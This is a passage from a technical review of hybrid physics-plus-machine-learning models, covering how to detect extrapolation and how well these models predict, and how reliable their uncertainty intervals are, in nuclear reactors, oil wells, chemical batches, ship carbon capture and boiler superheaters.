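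Other recent work also finds that hybrids usually predict better than purely learned models in new conditions. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) finds this for an unseen polymer recipe, and *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) finds it for unfamiliar interventions. In the second paper, every model, including the hybrid, became less accurate under those interventions.

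Comparisons with the base model alone are harder to find, but arguably more relevant to an engineer who already has a simulator. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) makes this comparison for a real four-rotor drone. On test flights similar to the training flights, a neural correction reduced the typical position error from 0.097 to 0.067 m (31%). On unfamiliar flights the correction helped less, reducing the error from 0.114 to 0.093 m (18%).

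The hybrid's error was 1.4 times as large on the unfamiliar flights as on the familiar ones. That is a good result for point predictions, but intervals set on the familiar flights would have been overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals would have covered only about 84% of the unfamiliar flights.

*Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares models of the masses of atomic nuclei, some with a physical formula as the mean and some without. The best models without the formula extrapolated almost as accurately as those with it, but their stated uncertainties matched their errors less well. The results also suggest that including the formula is not enough to predict the masses of the most exotic nuclei confidently.

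In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most (a rank correlation of 0.74). Physics that slows the growth of errors should therefore help maintain coverage, as long as the intervals don't narrow. An ensemble's intervals may narrow, because when its members share a base model, their spread can leave out much of the error, as it probably did in the nine-point heat flux models.

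### Detecting extrapolation

An engineer can at least check whether the inputs resemble the training data. The simplest check compares each input separately with a lower and upper bound. But if the refinery ran low flows only in winter and high flows only in summer, a low flow with warm summer water would pass, even though that combination never occurred.

The convex hull of the training data excludes points beyond the data's outer limits, but it can include gaps within them. If the plant has only ever run near half load and full load, for example, the hull also includes three-quarters load. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues therefore first test the data for holes and separate clusters. If they find any, they replace the hull with a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around the training points and can leave gaps out. *An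 Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) compares six such checks. The most accurate was generally an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that become separated after only a few splits.

The convex hull of the training data is useless for detecting extrapolation when there are many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 inputs, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Checking each input against its own training range has a similar problem. If each of 100 independent inputs has a 1% chance of leaving its range, 63% of new points will violate at least one bound. Giving the correction fewer inputs helps, and Yuchi and colleagues select the variables for their discrepancy model partly to reduce the risk of extrapolation.

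None of these checks measures the error itself. For surrogates of airflow simulators, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, use a signal closer to the error. They insert the predicted flow into the governing equations and measure how badly it violates them. For one widely used type of network, this violation had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the surrogate's error. The test can reveal that a surrogate imitates its simulator poorly, but not that the simulator leaves out some of the physics.

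When a check raises an alarm, engineers often reduce the learned correction, and Samadi and Schuppert list rules for doing this among the standard designs for hybrid models. The simulator then relies more on the base model, including any bias that model has outside the range of the training data.

### A changed plant with familiar inputs

After the refinery cleans its tubes, the flow rates and inlet temperatures look the same as before, but their relation to the outlet temperature has changed. Checks based on bounds, hulls, classifiers or density ratios use only the inputs, so none of them would flag the new data.

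The air-quality data in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark are a field example of this. A low-cost sensor estimated carbon monoxide on an Italian street, next to a reference instrument. They trained the models on data from before December and tested them through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter hours fell outside the earlier range. Yet from December to March, a Gaussian process's intervals covered only 69 to 74% of the measurements each month, and a deep ensemble's covered 77 to 84%. Both had covered at least 93% on held-out hours from before December. Winter weather and ageing had changed the relationship between the sensor's response and the carbon monoxide concentration, and validation on the earlier months did not reveal this.

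Weighted conformal prediction gave intervals for 32% of the winter hours, and the true value fell inside the interval in 95% of those hours. This coverage was not guaranteed, because the method's weights account for a change in the inputs, and the main change here was not in the inputs.

Detecting such a change requires new measurements of the output. If cleaning lowers the oil temperature by 2 °C and readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the first reading afterwards is four standard deviations from the prediction. Slow fouling is harder to detect because, at 0.1 °C per week, the drift takes five weeks to reach one standard deviation, though the average of 16 independent readings would then show it clearly.

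The engineer can also detect part of the change by including it in the model's inputs. If the inputs include the number of days since the last cleaning, an unusually long run without cleaning will appear as extrapolation. This works only for changes that somebody thought to log. If the refinery installed the hybrid model to replace the outlet thermometer, it has no new readings to help it detect the unlogged changes.

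## How have hybrid models been used in nuclear power?

Papers on nuclear hybrids use the word "deployment" for anything from adding a network to a research code to running one at a power plant. It is more informative to ask what people do with the predictions:

| Stage | What people do with the model | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | compare it with a more detailed simulation | no effect on a plant |
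| Retrospective test | compare it with past laboratory or plant measurements | no effect on a plant |
| Advisory use | consult it when planning, while other methods still check the plant's limits | usually wasted fuel, money or effort |
| Formal use | rely on it in the official case for a decision, such as a safety analysis | possibly unsafe operation |

Oktavian, Nistor and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating core physics and machine learning for improved parameter prediction*, trained a model to correct a low-fidelity simulation of a boiling water reactor core towards high-fidelity simulated results. Such a test shows whether a correction can learn the difference between two simulations, but it can't reveal an error that both share.

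### Heat flux models inside a reactor code

CTF is a program that calculates how water flows and boils between the fuel rods of a reactor. It estimates how close a rod is to losing its cooling by dividing the critical heat flux by the actual heat flux. Overpredicting the critical heat flux is unsafe because it can hide overheating. For example, if a rod gives off 1,100 kW/m² at a point where the true critical heat flux is 1,000 kW/m², the ratio is 0.91 and the rod is already overheating. A model that overpredicts the critical heat flux by 20% gives a ratio of 1.09, so the rod appears to be safe.

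Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, built three neural networks into the CTF code. Two correct the Biasi and Bowring correlations, and the third predicts the critical heat flux without a base model. Users can switch between them by changing one setting, and 1,000 predictions take less than 8 milliseconds. "Deployment" here means that the models are available in the code. Furlong and colleagues tested them only on past laboratory experiments.

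They trained the models on 80% of the full public database of 24,579 measurements and kept 2,458 randomly chosen measurements for the final test. They also tested the models on 224 dryout experiments that Bennett and colleagues published in 1967. Those experiments are not in the database, but their conditions lie well inside its range.

| Model | Database: mean error | Database: share of errors above 10% | Bennett: mean error | Bennett: share of errors above 10% |
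|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi correlation | 20.6% | 34% | 9.5% | 45% |
| Bowring correlation | 9.0% | 31% | 9.4% | 31% |
| Network alone | 3.3% | 4% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5% | 11% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Bowring hybrid | 2.9% | 3% | 6.1% | 21% |

(For the Bowring hybrid's mean error on the Bennett experiments, the paper's text gives 7.9% instead of the 6.1% in its table.)

Both hybrids were more accurate than their base models in both tests. But the Bennett experiments show that a random split can make a model look more accurate than it will be on new experiments. The mean errors of the Bowring hybrid and the network alone more than doubled on the Bennett experiments, although none of these required extrapolation. The Bowring hybrid had the best score on the database, but the Biasi hybrid was clearly better on the new experiments.

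The Bennett measurements are less precise than the database because the thermocouples were 8 to 30 cm apart, and dryout could have begun anywhere between two of them. This imprecision is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the Biasi hybrid had a mean error of only 3.6% on the same measurements.

The hybrids also overpredicted less. In the Bennett tests, the Biasi correlation was often too high between 750 and 1,250 kW/m², and the correction removed most of that error. Both hybrids still made some overpredictions between 1,250 and 1,500 kW/m², and the Bowring hybrid was also too high below 600 kW/m². Neither hybrid's error exceeded 25% in these experiments.

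The worst errors on the database are more worrying. They were 68% for the network alone, 607% for the Bowring hybrid and 4,446% for the Biasi hybrid, so the network without a base model was safer here. A positive prediction can't be more than 100% too low, so the hybrids' worst errors must be large overpredictions. These occurred at low heat fluxes, and the Biasi hybrid's outliers seem to follow those of the Biasi correlation, which is erratic outside its valid range.

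The mean errors in the table don't reflect these cases, because Furlong and colleagues left out each model's 12 largest errors on the database when they calculated the means. The 4,446% error alone would have added almost 2 percentage points to the Biasi hybrid's mean. They also left out the zero predictions that the correlations made in 18 of the Bennett cases, which are errors in the safe direction. A safety analyst would want the program to check whether the base correlation is valid before correcting it.

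None of the three installed models produces an uncertainty interval. Furlong and colleagues list using Bayesian networks and deep ensembles in CTF as future work, so the interval results discussed earlier for heat flux hybrids come from tests outside the reactor code.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

The training data come from single heated tubes with water inside, but reactor fuel is a bundle of rods with water flowing between them. Two further retrospective tests in CTF checked whether corrections learned from tubes also work in bundles.

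*Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) tested models on evenly heated bundles. A hybrid based on the standard look-up table had the lowest errors in all but one test case. In that case, the uncorrected Bowring correlation did better than every other model, so a correction learned from tubes doesn't always help for bundles.

*Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) covers square bundles with even and uneven heating. Most of the machine-learning models again beat the traditional methods. The best model overall, another look-up-table hybrid, had a median error of 14.6% with even heating and 14.9% with uneven.

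These errors are several times larger than those in tubes. An interval of ±10% around the Bowring hybrid's predictions would have covered about 97% of the measurements in the database test. In the bundles, the same interval around the best hybrid's predictions would have covered fewer than half. The comparison is rough because the two hybrids have different base models, but it suggests that intervals for bundles need to be set using bundle data.

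### The Nuclear Energy Agency benchmark

The largest comparison of machine-learning models for critical heat flux, organized by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, was also a retrospective test. Le Corre and colleagues count 48 models from 31 institutions in their detailed results but 47 from 30 in their overview. The participants included fuel suppliers, national laboratories and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which submitted its own neural network.

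The best models clearly beat the look-up table on the blind measurements within the range of the public database. The organizers also withheld about 250 measurements outside that range. In 219 of these, the tube was wider than 16 mm, the widest in the database, and the best models' errors were as low as half the look-up table's. Another 34 had a mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s, where the organizers could not compare the models with the table.

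Errors grew substantially in both extrapolation tests. Tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better than neural networks, especially to wide tubes. This is surprising, given how badly tree models did on the building data. Trees may have done better here because critical heat flux changes little with diameter in wide tubes, so the constant value that a tree predicts there is a reasonable guess. If so, the ranking reflects the behavior of this variable more than a general advantage of trees.

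The benchmark provides almost no evidence about hybrids. The published list gives each model's algorithm, inputs and output, and none is described as a correlation with a learned correction. Two entries are "residual neural networks", but that name usually refers to a network with shortcuts between its layers, and such a network need not contain a physical model. Several entries, including a Bayesian neural network and a deep Gaussian process, use methods that can produce uncertainty intervals, but the organizers compared only point predictions.

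Le Corre and colleagues also point out a weakness in the data that affects hybrids as well. In the database, critical heat flux is clearly correlated with the heated length of the tube, but they stress that length is not the cause. Nearly all the submitted models used heated length, and a model that depends on this correlation could fail in a reactor, where the heating varies along the rod. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* found that including heated length did not by itself make models transfer badly to unevenly heated bundles.

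Intervals are a main subject of the benchmark's next phase. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page, the full report on the first phase is due at the end of 2026, and the deadline for the first part of the second phase is September 2027. That part adds unevenly heated tubes and 2,215 measurements from ring-shaped channels, and fuel bundles will follow later.

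Westinghouse, whose Swedish subsidiary leads the benchmark, is also developing its own models. In *Utilization of AI/ML Technologies for Fuel Thermal-Hydraulic Methodology Development in Westinghouse*, Tatli, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe machine-learning methods for predicting critical heat flux in pressurized water reactors, which would help assess the fuel's thermal margin. The company presented a paper on the same subject, for reactor design, at an October 2025 session listed by the American Nuclear Society (2025). Tatli and colleagues call the methods "under development", so they have not yet reached advisory use. Using them in a licensed safety analysis would be formal use, and they would have to meet the regulator's criteria.

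### Timing the cleaning of steam generators

EDF, the French electricity company, wants to predict when its steam generators will need chemical cleaning. A steam generator transfers heat from the reactor's water to a second circuit, where water boils around a bundle of tubes. Over the years, iron oxide clogs the holes in the plates that hold the tubes in place. According to *Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, 2026), clogging is not considered a major safety threat, but it can make the tubes vibrate and, in extreme cases, break. Cleaning is expensive and requires a shutdown.

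Their framework works as follows:

1. **Run the physics code.** EDF's program, THYC-Puffer-DEPO, calculates the flow, the solubility of iron oxide and the growth of deposits over as much as 60 years. Seven of its inputs are uncertain, so the analysts give each a range and draw random values from it.
2. **Build a surrogate.** One run takes five to six hours. The analysts fit fast functions to about 1,000 runs and use these from then on.
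3. **Check the surrogate.** Conformal prediction on held-out runs gives an interval for the difference between the surrogate and the code.
4. **Collect observations.** Cameras can inspect the holes only during shutdowns, and usually only at the top plate. A regression model called ESTICOL fills some of the gaps by estimating clogging from routine plant tests.
5. **Update the inputs.** Bayesian updating favours input values whose predicted clogging matches the observations.
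6. **Adjust the curves.** A statistical filter, the ensemble Kalman smoother, moves the predicted clogging curves towards the observations.
7. **Estimate the remaining life.** For each curve, the program finds when clogging first reaches a chosen threshold. The spread of these times describes the uncertainty.

The framework combines a simulator with statistical models. It is a hybrid in a looser sense than the heat flux models because it does not add a neural network's correction to the simulator's output.

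Jaber, Remy and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics*, give the formula for the updating step. With m₁ camera observations y₁ and m₂ regression estimates y₂, the probability of an input value θ is

p(θ | y₁, y₂) ∝ ‖y₁ − G(θ)‖^(−m₁) · ‖y₂ − G(θ)‖^(−m₂)

G(θ) is the predicted clogging at the times of the observations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared errors. The analysts don't need to know the size of the noise in advance. With ten observations of one kind, a value of θ with twice the misfit of another is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times less probable. The distribution therefore narrows quickly as observations accumulate.

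The formula has no discrepancy term, so it treats all of the code's errors as independent noise. Under this assumption, tuning gives wrong parameters with narrow intervals. Jaber and colleagues considered adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do, but rejected it because nobody can be sure of choosing the right covariance. They instead average 12 surrogates with different settings and argue that this consensus is more accurate. Averaging can reduce the surrogates' own errors, but all 12 approximate the same code, so neither averaging nor the conformal check can detect the code's own bias.

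The results contain a sign of such bias. The most influential input is a calibration parameter that controls how fast deposits form. Jaber and colleagues fitted it separately for the periods before, between and after two kinds of cleaning, and its most probable value fell after each cleaning. They interpret this as a real slowdown in deposition. They may well be right, but then the parameter is compensating for an effect that the code's equations leave out, and its value after the next cleaning is unknown.

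Two other features probably make the intervals too narrow. The method updates one input at a time while holding the others fixed, so it misses some combinations that would fit equally well, which Jaber and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem. ESTICOL was also trained on camera inspections, so its estimates are not fully independent evidence. If the image analysis overstates clogging, ESTICOL will tend to overstate it too.

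Suppose clogging is now at 30%, the threshold is 50%, and the growth rate is between 2 and 4 percentage points a year. The remaining life is then 5 to 10 years. If updating narrows the growth rate to between 2.8 and 3.2 points a year, the remaining life narrows to between 6.3 and 7.1 years. But if growth slows to 2 points a year for a reason the code leaves out, the true remaining life is 10 years, which is outside the updated range but at the upper end of the original one.

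In a retrospective test on plant data, Jaber and colleagues report that the distribution of remaining life became narrower after updating, but they show this only in plots and give no figure in years. They also don't compare a forecast with a later inspection, which would test whether the narrower distribution is correct. EDF's maintenance engineers do not yet use the method, and Jaber and colleagues describe adding it to the company's software platform as a possible next step.

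### Planning fuel in boiling water reactors

One hybrid model, which has reached advisory use, predicts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its power limits. Engineers plan each fuel cycle with a core simulator before the reactor runs. During operation, detectors in the core measure the neutron flux, and the monitoring system uses their readings to adjust the simulator's results. The adjusted values often differ from the planned ones, by amounts that vary within and between cycles. Planners waste fuel if they leave too much margin, and operators may have to reduce power or rearrange the control rods if there is too little.

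In *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026) trained a neural network to predict the adjusted values from the planned ones. The network takes the simulator's three-dimensional maps of power and of the limit and returns a corrected map. They had data from 11 cycles of one reactor and held out each of the latest five in turn. The table gives the error in the highest value in the core, as a percentage of the limit.

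| Held-out cycle | Mean error, simulator | Mean error, corrected | Largest error, simulator | Largest error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| B | 2.9% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| C | 3.9% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| D | 5.1% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| E | 4.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 4.0% |

On average, the correction reduced the mean error by 72% and the largest error by 52%. Holding out whole cycles makes this a much better test than a random split. In most of the tests, though, the network could learn from cycles later than the one it predicted, and real planners don't have that data. Cycle E is the exception because it was still running. It had the lowest mean error, although its data covered only part of the cycle.

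The "true" values in this test are themselves calculations, so if the monitoring system has a bias that its detectors don't correct, the network learns to reproduce that bias.

The network doesn't output an uncertainty interval, but the table provides a rough one. If the next cycle is exchangeable with these five, there is about a one-in-six chance that its largest error will exceed 4.5%, the worst in the table. To guarantee 95% coverage in this way, the planners would need 19 held-out cycles, but the reactor's dataset has only 11 cycles. A change in fuel design could also make the next cycle different from all of them.

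Tunga and colleagues work for Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells the technology. They report that a variant is used commercially to manage fuel cycles. Southern Nuclear (2025) announced that it, Blue Wave and the power company Constellation had won an International Atomic Energy Agency award for the product. The announcement mentions bias reductions of "up to 75%", but it is better evidence that utilities use the product than that the product is accurate. The product's role is advisory because the monitoring system still tracks the limits while the reactor runs. A bad forecast would show up there and would probably reduce the plant's output.

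Blue Wave's tools also check sensors. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024), the tools flagged several detectors at the Limerick plant in 2023, and staff took these out of service. The next calibration confirmed that the detectors had been giving wrong readings. This is a success for advisory use, but the tools' error rate can't be calculated without a count of false alarms and missed faults.

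A sensor check of this kind may not need a simulator. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) compares two neural networks that predict a detector's reading, using data from four past fuel cycles. One network uses the current readings of other detectors, and the other uses the core simulator's projections. The second network's typical error was 2.7 times the first's. Fuel planners have to accept the larger error because the next cycle has no detector readings yet.

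## How have hybrid models been used in oil and gas, chemical plants and other power generation?

To decide how far to open the valve on each of its wells, an oil company needs to know how much each well produces. This is difficult to measure because oil, gas and water come up mixed together. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (Grimstad, Hotvedt and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to measure the flow. In a well test, operators send one well's output through a separator for a few hours and measure each fluid on its own. The error can be as low as 1% for oil and 2% for gas, but a well usually gets only one or two tests a month. A multiphase flow meter measures the mixture continuously, but it is expensive, drifts over time and often has an error of around 10%.

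A virtual flow meter is a program that estimates flow from cheaper measurements, mainly pressures, temperatures and the valve opening. Many oil and gas fields use one alongside their real meters. Most commercial versions rely on physical equations alone.

### The choke valve and its correction

The valve that controls a well's production is called a choke. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020), in *Developing a Hybrid Data-Driven, Mechanistic Virtual Flow Meter*, used a simple equation for the flow through it:

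mass flow = N · C_v(u) · Y · √(ρ(p₁ − p₂))

Here u is the valve opening, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures before and after the valve, ρ is the density of the mixture, and N converts the units. Y accounts for gas expansion and for the limit on flow, which stops increasing once the downstream pressure falls below a certain value. The flow coefficient C_v describes how easily fluid passes at each opening. Engineers usually start with a C_v curve from laboratory tests with water and then adjust it to the well.

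The equation depends on the fluid's density, which makes it sensitive to the fluid's composition. If the gas has a density of 40 kg/m³ and the oil 800 kg/m³, a mixture with 5% gas by mass has a density of about 410 kg/m³, and one with 6% gas has about 374. This difference lowers the computed mass flow by 4.5%. Operators often know the composition only from the last well test, so an error of this size can build up between tests even if the equation is correct.

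Hotvedt and colleagues built three models for each of ten wells at Edvard Grieg, a Norwegian oil platform. In the physical model, they tuned two liquid densities and a multiplier for the C_v curve. The hybrid replaces that curve with a small neural network that takes the valve opening and the composition as inputs. The third is a neural network with no physics. They trained all three on measurements from a multiphase flow meter and tested them on the last quarter of each well's record, a period of more than 200 days for some wells.

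The hybrid had the lowest error on some wells, but the physical model did better overall because its errors varied less from well to well. The network without physics failed badly on one well whose operating conditions had changed, but the hybrid did not. None of the models gave an interval, but about 70% of the predictions were within 20% of the meter's reading, so a range of ±20% would have had only about 70% coverage.

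Hotvedt and colleagues conclude that the original C_v curve was already good, so the network could improve it only slightly. The network's extra flexibility may also have done some harm. If the composition data were out of date or the meter had drifted during training, the network could have fitted those errors as part of the valve's behavior, and the fit would have become wrong once the errors changed.

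The tuned liquid densities are also hard to interpret because the network can offset much of an error in them by changing C_v.

### When the correction helps

A year later, Hotvedt, Grimstad and colleagues (2021) wrote in *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?* that nobody had yet shown hybrid flow meters to be superior. They looked for the conditions that favour a hybrid by using a simulated well, where they knew the truth. They generated the data with a detailed choke model, in which the flow area follows a curve as the valve opens. The simpler base model assumed that the area grows linearly.

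They corrected the base model in two ways. One network adds a correction to the predicted flow, and the other adjusts the flow area inside the equations, where the known error is. Two of their tests imitate an ageing oil field. In the first, the reservoir pressure falls and operators open the valve step by step to compensate. In the second, the valve stays fully open while the share of gas rises. They trained on the earlier data and predicted the later data, all of it noise-free.

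| Model | Mean error, falling pressure | Mean error, rising gas share |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, wrong flow area | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Base model with an additive correction | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Base model with a corrected flow area | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Network alone | 2.8 | 12.7 |
| Detailed physical model, tuned | 1.0 | 0.3 |

(The errors are in the simulator's units of volume flow.)

The wrong flow area causes a large error when the valve moves, and both corrections remove most of it. If the valve stays fully open, only one point on the curve matters, and tuning a single multiplier can correct it. The base model then needs no further correction, and both networks make its predictions worse as the gas share moves outside the range of the training data.

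Hotvedt and colleagues expected correcting the flow area to work best in the first test, because it targets the actual fault, but the additive correction did better. They recommend choosing between designs on a validation set taken from the most recent training data, which identified the best of the first four models in both tests. However, the additive hybrid's mean error was nearly twice as large on the later data as on the validation data, rising from 1.3 to 2.5 in the first test and from 4.9 to 9.0 in the second. If the errors were normally distributed, 95% intervals based on the validation errors would have covered only about 70% of the later values.

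The better physical model in the last row of the table, with its parameters tuned to the same data, beat every network. An engineer who knows the valve curve is wrong may gain more from replacing it than from training a network to correct it.

Hotvedt and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the noise. With few measurements, the hybrids were more accurate than the network alone, but beyond about 80 measurements all three had negligible errors. The measurements were unusually informative because they were spread independently over a wide range of conditions, whereas operators of real wells tend to keep production steady. As the noise increased, the hybrids lost accuracy almost as fast as the network alone, while the physical models lost hardly any.

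### Intervals for past and future flow

Grimstad and colleagues tested uncertainty intervals on 60 real wells in five oil and gas fields. They trained a separate Bayesian neural network for each well by variational inference. These networks don't include a simulator, so the results show what a learned model can do on this kind of data and apply to hybrids only indirectly.

They ran two tests, one for each main use of a virtual flow meter. To imitate filling a gap in old records, they held out three months from the middle of each well's history and trained on the data before and after. To imitate live use, they held out the last three months. The median error across wells was 4 to 6% in the first test and 8 to 13% in the second, depending on the version of the model. For the worst tenth of the wells, the error on future data was at least 24%, even with the best version.

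The first version fixes the noise level in advance, the second learns one level for each well, and the third also lets the noise grow with the flow. The table gives the coverage of their 95% intervals.

| Noise in the model | Past, well tests | Past, flow meters | Future, well tests | Future, flow meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92.4% | 100.0% | 37.5% | 99.5% |
| Learned, constant | 98.5% | 99.1% | 81.0% | 87.7% |
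| Learned, grows with flow | 100.0% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 90.0% |

The 37.5% probably comes from confusing the instrument's error with the model's. Grimstad and colleagues multiply an instrument's average error by √(π/2), or about 1.25, to get a standard deviation. A well test with an average error of 2% therefore contributes about ±5% to a 95% interval, and a flow meter with an average error of 10% contributes about ±25%. If the model's own error on future data is around 10%, the first range is far too narrow and the second is wide enough to hide the problem. A more accurate instrument can therefore worsen coverage when the analyst fixes the noise at the instrument's accuracy.

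Learning the noise helps because the noise term can absorb some of the model's error. The third version's coverage comes fairly close to 95% on future data, a respectable result for a network that has to extrapolate. But the figures are medians across wells, so coverage was lower for half of them, and only 14 wells had well-test data. Grimstad and colleagues advise using the intervals with caution, and note that a test against flow-meter readings can't detect a systematic error in the meter.

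Their standard for a commercially useful meter was an average error of at most 10% on at least 90% of wells, and no version met it in either test. They suggest frequent retraining because the wells keep changing. In a separate experiment, adding data more than about 18 months old did not improve the predictions. They also suggest hybrid models, whose physics might slow the growth of the error.

### A polymer batch with an unknown number of radicals

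In a chemical plant, the decision is often how to run a batch: at what temperature, with which ingredients and for how long. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* deals with methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. An added chemical, the initiator, breaks up into radicals. Each radical starts a chain that grows by taking up one molecule of the raw material, the monomer, after another. With M for the concentration of monomer and R for the concentration of radicals,

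dM/dt = −k_p · M · R

The growth constant k_p comes from chemistry. The radical concentration is hard to describe because it depends on how fast radicals form, move between molecules and destroy each other, so a neural network supplies it in what is called the serial design.

In the hardest test, the models were trained on 25 noisy measurements from each of two batches, at 55 or 60 °C. They then had to predict conversion, the share of monomer used up (from 0 to 1), in a batch at 70 °C with different starting concentrations. The hybrid's typical error was 0.013, compared with 0.31 for a network that learned the whole differential equation and 0.68 for one that predicted each time step from the last.

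The margin is huge, but the plant was a simulator that uses the same balance equation as the hybrid. The test could not reveal an error in the growth constant k_p, because the hybrid's value evidently came from that simulator. Measurements of conversion determine only the product of k_p and the radical concentration R. If the engineer's k_p is 10% too high at 60 °C, the network learns an R about 9% too low, and the predictions at 60 °C are still right. If k_p is 20% too high at 70 °C, the hybrid's reaction there runs about 9% too fast.

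The physical equations also cover only part of the extrapolation to 70 °C. The equation for k_p covers the effect of temperature on chain growth, but heat also makes the initiator break up faster, which changes the number of radicals. The network had to extrapolate that effect from two batches. The extrapolation worked well for the one recipe in the results, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would work for other recipes.

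The simulator leaves out transport effects as well. In a real reactor, the mixture thickens as the polymer forms, so radicals meet less often and the reaction can speed up. This effect is a good reason to use a network for the radical concentration, so a test on a real batch would be more informative than more simulated ones. The model gives no uncertainty interval, so an operator who wanted to stop the batch at 90% conversion could not tell how early or late the stop might be.

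### A carbon-capture controller for ships

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture*, used a hybrid model both to make predictions and to choose control actions. Their system, designed for a cargo ship, uses a liquid solvent to absorb carbon dioxide from the engines' exhaust. Heating the solvent releases the gas for storage. The exhaust provides some of the heat, and an additional diesel turbine provides the rest. Every 400 seconds, the controller sets how much fuel to burn in that turbine and how much solvent and seawater to pump.

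Zhang and colleagues used a simulated ship. They created a base model with errors by changing four constants in their detailed simulator. For example, they lowered the constant for mass transfer in the gas from 5.23 to 3.08. One network then estimates seven quantities that the simulator would otherwise have to solve for, and another adds a correction to each of the 103 state variables after every 40-second step.

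Over 20 simulated hours, the correction reduced the mean squared error in the state variables by 92%. However, the base model's equations were all correct, so the whole discrepancy was what Li and Xiong call parametric. Tuning the four constants could in principle have removed it without any network. With a real capture plant, the simulator's equations would also be inexact, and this test did not measure how well the networks would correct that kind of error.

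In a second test, they trained the hybrid only on slow steaming, with the engines at 40 to 70% of full load, and then changed the load.

| Engine load | Hybrid, mean squared error | Network alone, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70% (as in training) | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| 80 to 100% | 0.0101 | 0.0313 |
| 10 to 30% | 0.1852 | 0.8784 |

(Zhang and colleagues scaled the state variables before calculating the errors.)

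The hybrid did better at every load, although it had only a quarter as much training data. But at low load its typical error, the square root of these figures, was almost seven times as large as in training. Zhang and colleagues give no intervals. If the errors were normally distributed, 95% intervals based on the errors at the training loads would have had coverage of about 78% at high load and 23% at low load. They also don't report how the uncorrected base model performed at the new loads, so it is unclear whether the correction still helped there.

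The control results are more useful to a ship owner than the prediction errors. With the same control method, using the hybrid instead of the uncorrected base model cut the running cost from $0.273 to $0.262 per second, a saving of about $950 a day, and raised the share of carbon dioxide captured from 53.0% to 57.8%. A more conventional controller, which used the same hybrid to hold the plant near fixed targets, captured more carbon dioxide (62.7%) but cost $0.285 per second. The cheaper controller burned less fuel because the assumed carbon tax was low compared with the price of fuel.

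A controller can tolerate some prediction error because it starts each new calculation from the current state of the plant. In the simulation, the controller had exact values for all 103 state variables. On a ship, it would have to estimate many of them from a few sensors, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

The controller could also have used an interval around each predicted temperature. It has to keep the solvent in the heating vessel between 112 and 120 °C, but it treats each prediction as exact. If the predictions could be wrong by up to 2 °C, keeping them between 114 and 118 °C would keep the solvent within its limits at a slightly higher cost.

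### Superheater tubes in a gas-fired plant

Mukherjee and colleagues modelled a superheater in an operating plant. It heats steam to about 538 °C in 74 parallel tube circuits, each of which crosses the hot exhaust gas six times. The research was part of a project on monitoring boiler health, where the main decision is when to inspect or replace tubes.

Small temperature errors matter a lot for that decision. Metal under pressure slowly stretches at high temperature until it fails, a process called creep. Engineers often estimate the time to failure t, in hours, from the Larson–Miller relation, which keeps this quantity constant for a given stress:

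T · (20 + log₁₀ t), with T in kelvin

The simulator's typical error was largest at a sensor that measures the temperature of a tube wall, where it was 12.7 °C. The learned correction reduced it to 2.1 °C. Suppose a tube would last 100,000 hours at 540 °C. If the simulator predicted 540 °C but the wall was 12.7 °C hotter, the tube would last only about 41,000 hours. If the wall was 2.1 °C hotter, it would last about 86,000 hours.

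Most of this improvement did not depend on the hybrid's design. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained two larger networks that corrected all eight measured temperatures, one with the simulator's results as inputs and one without. The typical errors were at most 2.0 °C with those inputs and 2.1 °C without them.

The superheater has only five sensors on its tube walls, so predictions for most of the tubing still contain the simulator's error. Correcting the heat transfer inside the simulator would change the predictions for all the tubing, but Mukherjee and colleagues had ruled that design out. Where a sensor is working, the plant already measures the temperature, so a corrected prediction is useful mainly for forecasting or for noticing that the sensor has failed.

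The network returns a single temperature with no uncertainty interval, although the group's earlier work on the same superheater included a Bayesian method. For estimating tube life, an interval would have to cover the largest errors as well as typical ones.

### Grease in wind-turbine bearings

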